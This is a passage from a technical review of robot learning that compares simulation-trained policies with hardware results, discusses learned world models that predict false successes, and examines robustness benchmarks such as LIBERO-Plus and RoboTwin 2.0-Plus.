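They also retrained the best policy while holding one setting at a time fixed. Without variation in the masses of the arm's parts, real-world success fell from 89% to 64%. Without varied puck friction it fell to 48%, without varied timing to 29%, and without sensor noise to 25%. Each version had only 12 to 27 trials, so the order of the last three is uncertain. Still, timing and noise mattered at least about as much as friction, even though the task was to slide a puck.

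The test was easy in some respects. A push counted as successful if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target, slightly more than the puck's radius. A motion-capture system tracked the puck, so the policy did not have to process camera images, and it could correct its push about 25 times a second.

### Measuring the robot first

While randomisation works around the simulator's errors, system identification reduces them by adjusting the simulator's settings until simulated motions match recorded ones, as in the fitting formula from Stanford's course notes. Engineers can fit delays and control rates this way, as well as masses and friction.

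Researchers usually correct a simulation's structure before fitting its settings, as OpenAI did with a robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and compared the joint positions, which visibly disagreed. In the simulation, the two outer joints of a finger bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand, as on a human one, the joint nearer the palm bent first. No choice of settings could have removed this difference, so the researchers added an extra tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers before fitting the settings.

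When engineers can't identify the missing mechanism, a neural network can learn a correction from recorded data:

x′ = f(x, u, e) + r(x, u)

As before, f is the simulator, x the state, u the action and e the fitted settings. The new term r is a network trained on the differences between simulated and real motion. Aljalbout and colleagues describe uses of this approach for uncertain contacts, the airflow around fast drones and a soft pneumatic arm. The correction is also a learned model, so it can fail outside the conditions covered by its training data.

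The best-known learned correction covers only the motors. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each of its 12 joints contains a spring, which makes the joint's response hard to describe with equations. The researchers recorded the joints while moving the feet in wave patterns at many speeds and pushing the robot around by hand, collecting over a million samples in less than four minutes. They trained a small network on this data to predict the torque at a joint from its recent speeds and position errors, then added the network to an otherwise conventional simulator.

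On held-out recordings, the network's typical error was 0.74 newton metres, against 3.55 for the standard assumption of a perfect motor. The team then trained three walking policies that differed only in their motor model. On the real robot, the policy trained with perfect motors fell before completing a step, as did the one trained with a hand-built model that the team had spent over a week tuning. The policy trained with the learned motor model walked, and a version trained for speed ran at 1.5 m/s on hardware and 1.58 m/s in simulation.

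Hwangbo and colleagues also randomised the simulated robot, but only modestly, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and the positions of joints and centres of mass by up to 2 cm. They note that randomisation can reduce a policy's performance, and they didn't need much of it once they had measured the motors well.

### Letting the ranges widen by themselves

For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues matched the simulated cube to the real one only roughly. They relied instead on extremely broad randomisation, with a program choosing the ranges.

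The program starts from a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. It picks one setting, fixes it at the edge of its current range and draws the others at random from theirs. It then runs the policy and records the number of successes. After enough runs, it compares the average with two thresholds. If the average is above the upper threshold, the program moves the edge outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below the lower one, back in. Meanwhile, the policy trains on simulations drawn from the current ranges, so the ranges grow only as fast as the policy can handle them. Training from scratch on wide, fixed ranges was slower, and the wider the ranges, the longer it took.

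The researchers first compared policies on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested position after another until it drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 in a row. After about two weeks of training, a policy with ranges chosen by engineers averaged 42.5 turns in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A policy with automatic ranges and the same training time did about as well in simulation, averaging 40.5, but averaged 13.3 on the real hand, about five times as many. The policy with the widest ranges averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand, though it also had more computing and more training time. Each real-hand average comes from ten trials.

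The cube itself was much harder. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to perform 43 rotations and flips in sequence. The best policy, which used sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned, got at least halfway in six of ten trials and finished in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

The team's vision network provides the clearest evidence that randomising appearance helps. When trained without randomisation, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulated images and 129° in real ones. When trained with it, the errors were 6.5° in simulated images and 7.8° in real ones.

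### Rebuilding the real scene

Rebuilding a real scene in simulation, as World Labs does, removes much of the guesswork in choosing ranges for the simulation's settings. Many such pipelines use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. *GASE* (2026) automates the process and compares manipulation policies trained on 50 simulated samples with policies trained on 50 real ones. In tests on a real robot, the simulation-trained policies succeeded more than 60% of the time, within 10% of the success rate of those trained on real samples.

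But a simulated scene can look right and still respond wrongly to touch. *ConCent* (2026), which builds simulations around the contacts in a single human demonstration, argues that earlier reconstruction systems aim for accurate appearance and shape but neglect the fine details of contact. If those details are wrong, neither fitting parameters nor randomising them helps much. *AffordSim* (2026) also rebuilt its workspace with Gaussian splatting. The best of its five policies succeeded in 25% of real trials overall, including 40% at putting a banana on a plate and 10% at hanging a mug on a rack. The same tasks were easy or hard in simulation, so much of the difficulty evidently came from the tasks or the policies rather than from the transfer to the real world.

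World Labs checks how objects respond to touch. But it does not report the number of attempts for its hour-long runs on real robots, so those runs are hard to compare with a success rate.

### Recent results on hardware

Three studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison between simulation and hardware. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* tested a flexible, tendon-driven arm that wraps around objects. *HUMANO* trained humanoid robots to pick up an apple, push a chair, put a banana in a tray and move a basket. *Zero-HLM* also used a humanoid and taught it a task with 100 simulated demonstrations.

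| Robot and task | Success in simulation | Success on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible arm, grasping | 73% | 76% |
| Flexible arm, operating a switch | 73% | 78% |
| Humanoid, average of four tasks | 72.5% | 45% |
| Humanoid, one task | 39% | 35% |

The flexible arm had 21 and 23 hardware trials, too few to show that it does better outside the simulator, but enough to rule out a collapse in performance. The 27.5-point drop in *HUMANO* is probably real, since it is based on 80 simulated and 40 real trials. These figures are for the best of three policies, each trained on only 40 simulated demonstrations per task. The robot in the last row had the smallest loss among the humanoids but also performed the worst.

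*Zero-HLM* also tested a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations, which succeeded 40% of the time on hardware and 31% in simulation. Each policy did better in the type of environment it was trained in. This suggests that the gap is partly due to familiarity with the training environment, and that policies don't always do better in simulation.

Other humanoid results are higher but less complete. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a robot in more than 150,000 simulated scenes to walk up to an object and grasp it, and the robot succeeded 73.3% of the time in new real scenes. *VIRAL* (2025) had a humanoid walk between tables, putting down and picking up objects, for up to 54 cycles. Its training varied lighting, materials, camera settings and sensor delays, and the researchers matched the simulated hands and cameras to the real ones. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy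 Transfer* (2025), a simulation-trained humanoid opened various real doors up to 31.7% faster than people steering the same robot. None of the three used real-world training data. The *VIRAL* figure is a best run and the door-opening figure compares completion times, so neither shows how often the robot failed.

### Whether contact explains why walking transfers better

Roboticists often attribute the success of walking to its simple contacts. A foot on a hard floor is close to the simulator's assumption of two stiff bodies with a limit on friction. But a hand touches an object in several places at once, and the engineers may not know the object's weight, shape or surface. *TDC* (2026) calls the mismatch between simulated and real contact dynamics the central challenge for tasks that depend on touch, and says that system identification can't fully solve it because the contact models are too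 simple.

The ANYmal results only partly fit this explanation. All three motor models ran with the same contact solver, but two of the resulting policies fell over at once. Good contact simulation may have been necessary, but the choice of motor model determined whether the robot could walk. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained ANYmal to get up after a fall, which involves complicated contacts because its body and folded legs press against the ground and each other in many places. It succeeded from all nine starting positions, including one that was almost upside down.

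Manipulation results don't follow a simple pattern either. The flexible arm depends on contact along its whole length, yet its performance didn't drop measurably on hardware. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) combines a learned policy that chooses where to touch an object with an MPC planner that controls the contact. On hardware, this combination succeeded in every trial for most objects when pushing them to targets, and in 88% of trials when repositioning objects against a surface. With the same contact physics, a single network trained to do everything succeeded 35% of the time, and the planner alone never succeeded.

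Differences in images, contact and walking control can all limit transfer from simulation. *Zero-HLM* replaced simulated images with real ones but kept the simulated actions, and concluded that the actions transferred while the difference in images was an important limitation. In *HuGo* (2026), language models write the code that directs a humanoid. The best programs for two tasks succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of real trials, close to their simulated rates, but some others succeeded less often than in simulation. Contact contributed to the drop, as did the walking controller, which followed commands for small, slow steps less reliably on the real robot, even though walking is supposed to transfer well.

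A better explanation is probably how much error each task tolerates. A walking robot can put its foot down a centimetre off and correct its balance on the next step, but a gripper that is a centimetre off may miss the object or crash into the table. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) offers some direct evidence. With the table 6 mm higher than expected, a rigid gripper lifted its object in 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A gripper that gives slightly on contact raised lifts to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%. The policy and the simulator were unchanged, so the improvement came from the softer gripper reducing the effect of the same error.

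Walking is also easier to prepare for in simulation because the most important thing to model is the robot itself. Hwangbo's team could measure ANYmal's motors once and use the results on any floor, but a robot that handles household objects keeps encountering new masses and surfaces.

### Whether better scenes and more computing will close the rest

Advocates of broad simulation can reply that many of these failures come from simulations that were too crude or too few. World Labs proposes using results on hardware to improve the simulated world, which then produces better training data. Vedder points out that most of the computing used to train language models now goes into reinforcement learning, and expects robots to follow. Some evidence supports the advocates' view. On the OpenAI hand, broader simulation ranges and longer training kept improving the real-world results. In *FetchMan*,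 reinforcement learning improved the policy beyond what imitating simulated demonstrations could achieve.

More computing helps most when the simulator already contains the right mechanisms and training needs to cover their possible values. If the contact model is crude, more computing only produces more crude contacts. It also has diminishing returns on at least one well-known task. In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand had the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice with the cube but finished the full sequence in only two of ten trials. Simulators and training methods have improved since then, but more practice in the 2019 simulator could not have added a mechanism that the simulated cube lacked.

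Better reconstruction from photographs can supply the shape and appearance of a kitchen, but somebody has to push or lift the objects to measure their friction and weight. These measurements also go out of date. When OpenAI's researchers reran an older block-turning policy on their updated equipment, its average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0, which they attributed to changes in the setup. ANYmal's policies held up better, working for more than three months despite about 2 kg of added equipment and a replacement joint drive whose spring was three times as stiff.

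## Whether predicted outcomes match what the robot's actions cause

A conventional simulator can't reproduce a mechanism that its engineers left out. An action-conditioned world model avoids that problem because it learns what tends to follow an action from recordings instead of using hand-written physics. Its predictions therefore depend on what happened in those recordings, and in most of them the robot succeeded.

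### Training the model and running it forward

The training method that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, use is typical. Each example consists of starting images from three cameras, an instruction, 32 actions and the 32 video frames that followed. A separate network compresses the video into a list of numbers, x₀. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

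x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The model receives this mixture along with t, the starting images, the instruction and the actions. It outputs u, its estimate of the direction from the video towards the noise, and training minimises

‖u − (ε − x₀)‖²

To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and moves against u in small steps, here 20 per clip, until only the video is left.

To predict further ahead, the model starts each new clip from frames it has just generated, so errors can compound. Chen and colleagues chained seven clips this way in one experiment, covering 224 actions. If the first clip wrongly ends with a cup in the gripper, the model predicts the effects of the remaining actions as if the robot were holding the cup.

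The training formula doesn't require the model to use the actions. In a demonstration, a model can predict most of what will happen from the scene, since a gripper hovering over an orange is probably about to pick it up. The model can therefore reach a low error by relying on the scene, and this weakness shows only when someone gives it an action that would be unexpected in that scene.

### Why successful demonstrations teach a model to expect success

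Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, a test of robot world models, write this tendency as a product. With V for the predicted video, o for the starting image and a for the actions,

p(V | o, a) ∝ p_prior(V | o) × p_residual(V | o, a)

The outcome a model predicts depends on the probability it assigns to each future from the scene alone, and on how strongly the actions favour one future over another. Suppose a robot grips a cup too weakly to lift it, and that 95% of the lifts in the training data succeeded. From the scene alone, the odds of success are 19 to 1. If the model has learned that such a weak grip favours a drop by 5 to 1, the combined odds are still 19 to 5 in favour of success, and the model shows a successful lift 79% of the time.

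Yang and colleagues measure how often a model shows success after actions that should fail, an error they call optimism bias. They start from a successful series of actions and alter it, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it. One model they tested was DreamDojo, a world model with 2 billion parameters. Further training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot, most of them successful, raised the share of normal tasks DreamDojo completed from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of failures it showed as failures from 48.7% to 23.1%.

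Part of that fall may be because a model that seldom shows a finished task also seldom shows a false success. Nor can the training fully explain optimism bias, because a 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo preserved only 12.8% of failures both before and after that training. Yang and colleagues also inferred from basic physics that the altered actions would fail, without running them on a robot.

### Checking predictions against real robots

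*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the first image and full series of actions from a real recording, lets it generate the rest of the video open loop, and compares the result with the recording.

The test has 335 episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water and opening drawers. People operated two-armed robots in 175 of them (100 with the AgiBot G2 and 75 with YAM) and used their own hands in another 100. A learned policy controlled the AgiBot G2 in the other 60. The human-operated episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts each, about 40% of which fail. Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five on robots and three on human hands, with one in both groups. Before the AgiBot tests, they trained the models on 1,779 other episodes from that robot, in which about 20% of the attempts failed or were clumsy.

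Three scores, each from 0 to 100, make up the main result. For physical correctness, a vision-language model looks at the real image at the end of each attempt and writes statements about it, such as that the banana is on the table. It then checks which of the statements hold in the predicted image. Spatial alignment measures whether the arms and objects are in the same places as in the real video throughout. Fidelity compares the appearance of those regions and leaves out the background. The overall score is the average:

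overall = (physical correctness + spatial alignment + fidelity) / 3

Models that generate several camera views are also scored on whether they place the arm correctly in every view. When 119 participants compared pairs of predictions, they agreed with the scores 88% to 93% of the time.

In one fruit-picking attempt, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit. The model received the same movements and generated a video in which the gripper held it. A planner that relied on this model could choose those movements, because the predicted result looks just like a good grasp. Suppose three fruits were in view and the other two stayed where they were. The predicted image would be right about those two and score 67 for physical correctness, even though the model got wrong the only thing the action was supposed to change. A model that scores 60 has therefore predicted at most 60% of attempts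 entirely correctly, and probably fewer.

The results for the human-operated AgiBot G2 were:

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole episodes | Physical correctness, whole episodes | Spatial alignment, whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 60.26 | 73.49 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 33.43 | 25.26 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 37.97 | 18.10 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 38.31 | 29.44 |
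| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 42.06 | 37.60 |

The ranking over the first 30 seconds poorly predicts the ranking over whole episodes. Cosmos 3 dropped from second to last, while IRASim rose from last to second.

These totals combine several faults that need different remedies. A model may ignore the action and predict that the arm moves somewhere else. It may predict the arm's motion correctly but get the contact wrong, as with the missed fruit, or its prediction may start out correct and gradually diverge from what the robot actually does.

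### Ignoring the action

Chen and colleagues built a test called WorldEcho for actions unlike an expert's. It includes experts' actions replayed from a different starting scene, slightly altered expert actions, a learned policy's actions, and others drawn from the whole range of feasible movements. A simulator runs each of the 1,750 series to provide the correct outcome. Another network then estimates the position and orientation of the robot's hands in the generated video, and the test measures the distance from the correct ones:

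d = √( w₁²‖p̂ − p‖² + w₂²θ² )

Here p̂ and p are the predicted and correct positions of a hand, θ is the angle between its predicted and correct orientations, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The test aligns the predicted and correct movements in time before averaging these distances, so a prediction isn't penalised if the hand arrives slightly late.

All six models that Chen and colleagues trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on the unfamiliar actions. Their average hand error grew by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 cm, enough to make many grasps miss. They also produced more videos with broken or vanishing arms. The official score gives each such video a fixed error of 0.3, which can account for most of the score. One version of the model Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest hand error, 0.0127, but 11% of its videos failed the visual check. The penalty added about 0.034, bringing its score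 to 0.0445.

In one case, a policy tried to empty a cup into a bin. In the simulator, its actions failed to pick up the cup, but the world model generated a video of the robot lifting the cup and pouring. On another task, Chen and colleagues trained a policy partly on generated videos, and its success rate fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%. Similar prediction errors may have contributed to the drop.

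Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBagel*, altered the actions they gave to two models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They added random noise, multiplied the actions by factors between 0.8 and 1.2, or shifted them one time step earlier or later. The table shows PSNR, which measures how closely the generated videos matched the reference videos pixel by pixel. Higher values mean a closer match.

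| Actions given to the model | WorldBagel | RynnVLA-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.88 | 21.74 |
| With random noise | 23.64 | 21.38 |
| Scaled | 23.57 | 21.91 |
| Shifted by one step | 23.41 | 20.94 |
| None | 22.32 | 21.18 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that WorldBagel has a better grasp of how actions affect the scene, while RynnVLA-002 tends to repeat movements it has already seen. But the scores support this only if the researchers re-ran the simulator with the altered actions to make new reference videos, which is unclear from their description of the test. If the reference videos show the original actions, a model that ignored actions completely would show no drop in score when they were altered. PSNR is also insensitive to the effects of actions, since most pixels in a robot video belong to a background that hardly changes. Even removing the actions altogether lowered WorldBagel's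 PSNR by only about 1.6 points.

### Getting the contact wrong

WorldEcho follows the robot's hands, so it can't show whether an object moved correctly. WorldOracle can show this because it scores arms and objects separately. Every model did worse on objects than on arms or hands in every part of the test. For example, over the first 30 seconds of the human-operated AgiBot episodes, Cosmos 3's spatial alignment was 89.4 for the arms but 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim's was 78.8 and 29.1.

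In one drawer episode, the predicted arm stayed close to the real one, with a spatial alignment of 80.8 around the end of the attempt. But the real robot closed all the drawers, while the prediction showed one still open and scored zero for physical correctness. In a towel episode, by contrast, the model correctly showed the gripper holding the yellow towel, but the predicted arm and towel followed such a different path from the real ones that the spatial alignment was 9.7.

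These cases are better evidence of faulty contact than GE-Sim 2.0's overall scores of 73.49 for spatial alignment and 60.26 for physical correctness. The two scores measure different things on different scales, so the 13-point difference means little by itself. The episodes in which a policy controlled the robot are more informative because they allow a comparison between models. In those episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher than IRASim on spatial alignment (78.7 against 51.6) but no better on physical correctness (57.0 against 62.2). With only 60 episodes, the difference in physical correctness is within the margin of error.

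Picking fruit was GE-Sim 2.0's weakest task. Catching a small fruit with a gripper can depend on hidden friction, grip force and differences of a few millimetres that are hard to judge from a starting image. Pouring water went better than expected given its complicated physics, perhaps because a cup is large and easy to locate.

### Turning generated videos into robot actions

A video can also be wrong because no robot could carry it out. Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, tested this on nine real tasks. They gave video models a starting image and an instruction, but no actions, and used an inverse model to infer the actions that would produce each generated video. A real robot then carried out those actions.

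The robot never succeeded with videos from three of the eight models, and it succeeded between 2% and 10% of the time with videos from three others. The best two models, both from the WoW family and trained on robot data, reached 18.5% and 40.7%. A realistic appearance helped little. The commercial generator Hailuo was among the best at producing videos that people mistook for real ones, but the robot succeeded with only 2.5% of them.

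This test addresses a different question from WorldOracle's, and it can't show whether the models would have followed actions because they received none. It more closely resembles how a WAM works when it generates the future first and then finds actions to match. Some of the failures may also come from the inverse model, which was trained only on real recordings and may give wrong results for videos with slightly distorted arms or objects. Fan and colleagues treat this as part of the test because they argue that the inverse model should work on a sufficiently realistic video as it does on a real recording.

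### Drifting over time

All five models in the AgiBot test got worse as their predictions grew longer. GE-Sim 2.0's overall score fell from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over the first two minutes, while the other four scored between 26.7 and 35.1 over the same two minutes. Cosmos 3 was the best of those four for the first minute, before IRASim overtook it.

Drift affects positions more than outcomes. On the YAM robot, Cosmos 3's spatial alignment fell from 68.9 over 30 seconds to 34.6 over whole episodes, but its physical correctness only fell from 67.8 to 62.9. With human hands, the alignment of another model, JointControlVideo, fell from 57.2 to 23.8, while its physical correctness stayed at about 56. The models may have kept these correctness scores without tracking the interaction accurately. A drawer is either open or closed, so a model that has lost track of the hand can still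 be right about the drawer by luck or because nothing touched it.

Long predictions matter most when a model replaces the real world for minutes at a time, as when developers use it to train or evaluate a policy. A robot that uses model predictive control avoids most of the drift but not the missed fruit, because that error can occur in the first grasp.

### Whether failures in the training data and image maps help

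Such faults may come from narrow training data, in which case recordings of failed attempts could teach a model what failure looks like. In WorldOracle, the AgiBot training data already contained failures, and models still showed grasps that never happened. But Duan and colleagues didn't train a version without the failures, so we can't tell how much including them helped.

Chen and colleagues made a controlled comparison, although it covered a broader range of actions than failures alone. They trained each of their six models once on expert demonstrations and once on a mixture that also included the unfamiliar kinds of action. The mixture reduced every model's error. Ctrl-World's fell from 0.0379 to 0.0293, and Motus's fell from 0.0708 to 0.0371. When they added the new data to their own model one kind at a time, the actions of learned policies brought the largest improvement, but they added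 those last, and the same data might have helped less on its own.

Their training method, WorldSync, also penalises a model directly for ignoring its actions. It uses pairs of recordings, A and B, that start from the same scene but continue with different actions. The model receives the same pure noise for both. Its target is ε − x₀, so the noise cancels when one target is subtracted from the other:

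(ε − x₀ᴬ) − (ε − x₀ᴮ) = x₀ᴮ − x₀ᴬ

Training therefore minimises

‖(uᴬ − uᴮ) − (x₀ᴮ − x₀ᴬ)‖²

A model that ignores its actions gives the same output twice, so the first bracket is zero and the penalty is the full difference between the two real videos. WorldSync also trains the model's internal features to encode how the hands will move. In a smaller comparison, broader data cut the hand error from 0.0314 to 0.0204, and adding the penalty and the feature training cut it to 0.0138.

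In the main comparison, WorldSync's score of 0.0234 was practically the same as DreamDojo's 0.0237 when trained on the broader data, although DreamDojo had the advantage of earlier training on a large collection of human video. Policies on real robots also improved more with WorldSync than with a version of Ctrl-World trained only on expert demonstrations, but those two setups differed in data, model and training method.

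The other proposed remedy is to tie actions to positions in the image. GE-Sim 2.0 receives its actions as maps that show where the robot's hands should appear in the picture, so it doesn't have to infer from a list of numbers where a movement will end up. It had the best spatial alignment on both robots, but Duan and colleagues say their comparison doesn't establish the maps as the cause. GE-Sim 2.0 also differs from its rivals in architecture, memory and earlier training, which included a close relative of the AgiBot G2. On YAM, which looks less like that robot, its lead over the next best model shrank from about 20 points to 7 over the first 30 seconds. Over whole YAM episodes, Cosmos 3 scored higher on physical correctness, 62.9 to 49.4.

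The closest thing to a direct test gives little support for using maps. Chen and colleagues trained nine versions of the same video model on the same data, each with a different way of supplying the actions. The best version used the action's numbers to adjust every layer of the network and had a hand error of 0.0137. The three that used maps had errors between 0.0318 and 0.0342, and GE-Sim 2.0's method was the worst of the nine. The test used single 32-frame clips in simulation, so maps might still help keep longer predictions from drifting. It also measured error only for the hands, so it doesn't show whether either method would have predicted the missed fruit.

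## Whether robots that predict outcomes fail less often in altered scenes

A robot can act well even when its model predicts outcomes poorly. The model might predict a successful grasp when the real gripper would miss, but learning to predict may still have made the robot better at acting. Advocates of WAMs expect this benefit to be largest in unfamiliar scenes. To test this, researchers take WAMs and VLAs that succeed in familiar scenes, alter the scenes, and measure how often they still succeed.

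### Seven changes to a scene

The most common test is LIBERO-Plus, which extends the LIBERO benchmark. A policy learns LIBERO's 40 single-arm tasks in ordinary scenes, then is tested on 10,030 altered versions without further training. *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) bases its seven kinds of alteration on a review of earlier robustness tests. They affect the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects.

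Zhang and colleagues built a two-armed counterpart, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, with 50 tasks. It applies one kind of change at a time and runs each task 50 times per change. The camera change moves the robot's head camera up to 15% closer and turns it by up to 5° about each axis, but leaves the two wrist cameras in place. The pose change shifts every arm joint at random, typically by about 6° and at most 13°. The light changes in colour, direction and shine, and the walls, floor and table change in colour and texture. The noise change adds blur or fog. The layout change scatters 3 to 15 irrelevant objects over the table and moves the relevant ones by a couple of centimetres. Half of the reworded instructions describe an object by its use instead of its name, and others surround the request with small talk.

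Neither test alters mass or friction, so the results say nothing about hidden physical changes.

### LingBot-VA against π0.5

The table gives success rates, in percent, on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. LingBot-VA is a WAM, and π0.5 and X-VLA are VLAs. Motus is a hybrid that learns to predict video but produces actions with a separate part of the network.

| Change | LingBot-VA | Motus | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
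| None | 92.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| Camera | 28.9 | 21.6 | 45.6 | 23.2 |
| Starting pose | 36.2 | 85.0 | 27.6 | 65.2 |
| Language | 87.3 | 83.2 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
| Light | 89.0 | 84.6 | 49.6 | 63.1 |
| Background | 91.3 | 84.4 | 71.7 | 58.6 |
| Noise | 80.9 | 43.1 | 64.9 | 49.7 |
| Layout | 87.9 | 82.8 | 56.8 | 34.8 |
| Reported total | 74.2 | 71.5 | 58.6 | 53.1 |

LingBot-VA scores highest on five of the seven changes and has the highest total, but that total is an average that includes the unaltered scenes. Over the seven changes alone, LingBot-VA averages 71.6%, which is 78% of its score in unaltered scenes. The same ratio is 80% for Motus, 78% for X-VLA and 71% for π0.5. LingBot-VA is therefore the best policy in altered scenes largely because it is the best in unaltered ones. It loses about the same share of its successes as X-VLA, which doesn't predict the future.

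Moving the head camera slightly closer and turning it by a few degrees cuts LingBot-VA's success by more than two thirds, even though the wrist cameras still work normally.

On LIBERO-Plus, the VLA π0.5 succeeds in 85.7% of trials, ahead of the WAMs Cosmos-Policy (82.2%) and GE-Act (80.3%). Cosmos-Policy succeeds in 96.5% of trials under altered light and 92.7% with noise, but only 75.8% with a moved camera and 63.3% with a changed starting pose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining helps with noise, lighting and layout but offers limited benefit when the geometry of the scene changes.

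That pattern may have more to do with the benchmarks than with WAMs. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, LingBot-VA scores 36.2% with a changed starting pose and 91.3% with a changed background. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists almost the reverse for LIBERO-Plus, where the same model scores 83.0% with a changed starting pose and 53.1% with a changed background.

### How much the training data explains

RoboTwin's training set may explain the reversal. For each task, it has 50 demonstrations in clean scenes and 500 in randomised ones. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust-WAM* that the randomised scenes vary the objects' positions, the textures and the lighting, so a policy trained on them has already seen several of the changes in the test. LingBot-VA does worst when the camera position or starting pose changes, and the paper lists neither among the variations in the training scenes.

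Yan and colleagues also trained LingBot-VA on the clean demonstrations alone. It succeeded in 81.2% of clean scenes and 29.8% of randomised ones. Training data makes an even larger difference for Fast-WAM, a WAM that learns to predict video during training but produces only actions at run time. *ST-WAM* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fast-WAM succeeds in 91.8% of randomised scenes when trained on the full set. In *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded in 1.8% after training on only the clean demonstrations. The full set is eleven times as large, so the number of demonstrations may explain some of the difference. Still, how robust a design looks can depend heavily on its training data.

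The policies in Zhang and colleagues' comparison also had very different training before they were used on either benchmark. π0.5 was trained on web images, recordings of many kinds of robot, and 400 hours of mobile robots handling objects. Cosmos-Policy is a video model fine-tuned directly on 185 demonstrations of the task. Zhang and colleagues infer that video pretraining reduces the need for varied robot data. That is a reasonable inference from those two systems, but Fast-WAM also starts from a video model and skips the robot pretraining, and it scores only about 50% on LIBERO-Plus.

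Repeating a test can change the result. The benchmark's original overall score for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, is 53.6%, but Zhang and colleagues got 69.4% when they ran π0 themselves. With a moved camera, π0 scored 13.8% in the original test and 61.0% in theirs. The 15.8-point difference in overall score is more than four times the gap between π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy.

*OpenWAM* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about robustness. It finds no substantial overall gap between WAMs and VLAs, though WAMs do better in familiar scenes and VLAs do better in unfamiliar ones. It also reports that enough varied pretraining can make up for either weakness. Both this finding and Zhang and colleagues' are compatible with training data mattering more than whether a policy predicts outcomes.

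The robots may also behave differently in ways that success rates don't measure. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that WAMs often make more progress towards the right object and disturb irrelevant objects less. But it describes this evidence as associative, and the publicly released models it compares in simulation again differ in more than prediction.

### The cost in speed

Predicting outcomes takes time. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 produced a chunk of actions in 63 milliseconds. The fastest WAM, GE-Act, took 300 milliseconds, 4.8 times as long, and Cosmos-Policy took 390.

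LingBot-VA's setting for real robots takes 480 milliseconds, but its RoboTwin setting takes 5.2 seconds to produce 32 actions. RoboTwin's robot carries out 25 to 30 actions a second, so those 32 actions last little more than one second. Most of the delay comes from generating the future by removing noise in small steps. The RoboTwin setting uses 25 steps for the future and 50 for the actions, while the real-robot setting uses three and five. A simulator can pause while the model computes, but around a real robot, objects may move during the delay. The 74.2% total therefore doesn't measure how robust LingBot-VA would be at a speed that a real robot could use.

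### A planner that fails when the canvas changes colour

A planner depends on its predictions more directly than a WAM does, because it chooses actions by comparing their predicted results. Maes and colleagues tested this on the block-pushing task Push-T with models including LeWorldModel (LeWM), which follows LeCun's JEPA approach. Changing the colour of the canvas under the block cut LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6.0%, although the colour didn't affect how the block moved.

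If an unfamiliar colour distorts the features, the actions whose predicted outcome best matches the goal picture may no longer move the block to the goal. A JEPA model can in principle leave out irrelevant details such as this colour. But LeWM learns its features from the training recordings, and recordings in which the canvas never changes colour don't train it to ignore the colour. Prediction error also did not show which plans would fail.

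The 50.8% in the unaltered scene is well below the 94% that the best method reached in the platform's main comparison, perhaps because the two tests were not equally hard. The platform can take a trial's start and goal from a recorded run, which guarantees that a known series of actions connects them. It can also choose both at random, which may put the goal much further away. The effect of the colour change should therefore be measured from 50.8%, not 94%.

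### Predicting the training scene instead of the real one

When WAMs that generate video are given altered scenes, their predicted videos can visibly drift back towards the look of the training scenes. Wang and colleagues call this training-distribution hallucination. They tested LingBot-VA and a version of Fast-WAM that generates video alongside its actions, both trained only on LIBERO, on scenes from LIBERO-Plus. They checked 180 predictions by hand, covering both models and changes of background, light and camera, and found clear hallucination in 70.6%.

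One suspected cause of failure in altered scenes is the way these models store images. Most video models work on a compressed version of each frame, produced by a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress a picture so that another network can rebuild it. The compressed version has to include the colour of the tablecloth for the rebuilt picture to be accurate, even though the colour is irrelevant to the task. DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, produces features that depend more on which objects are present and where they are.

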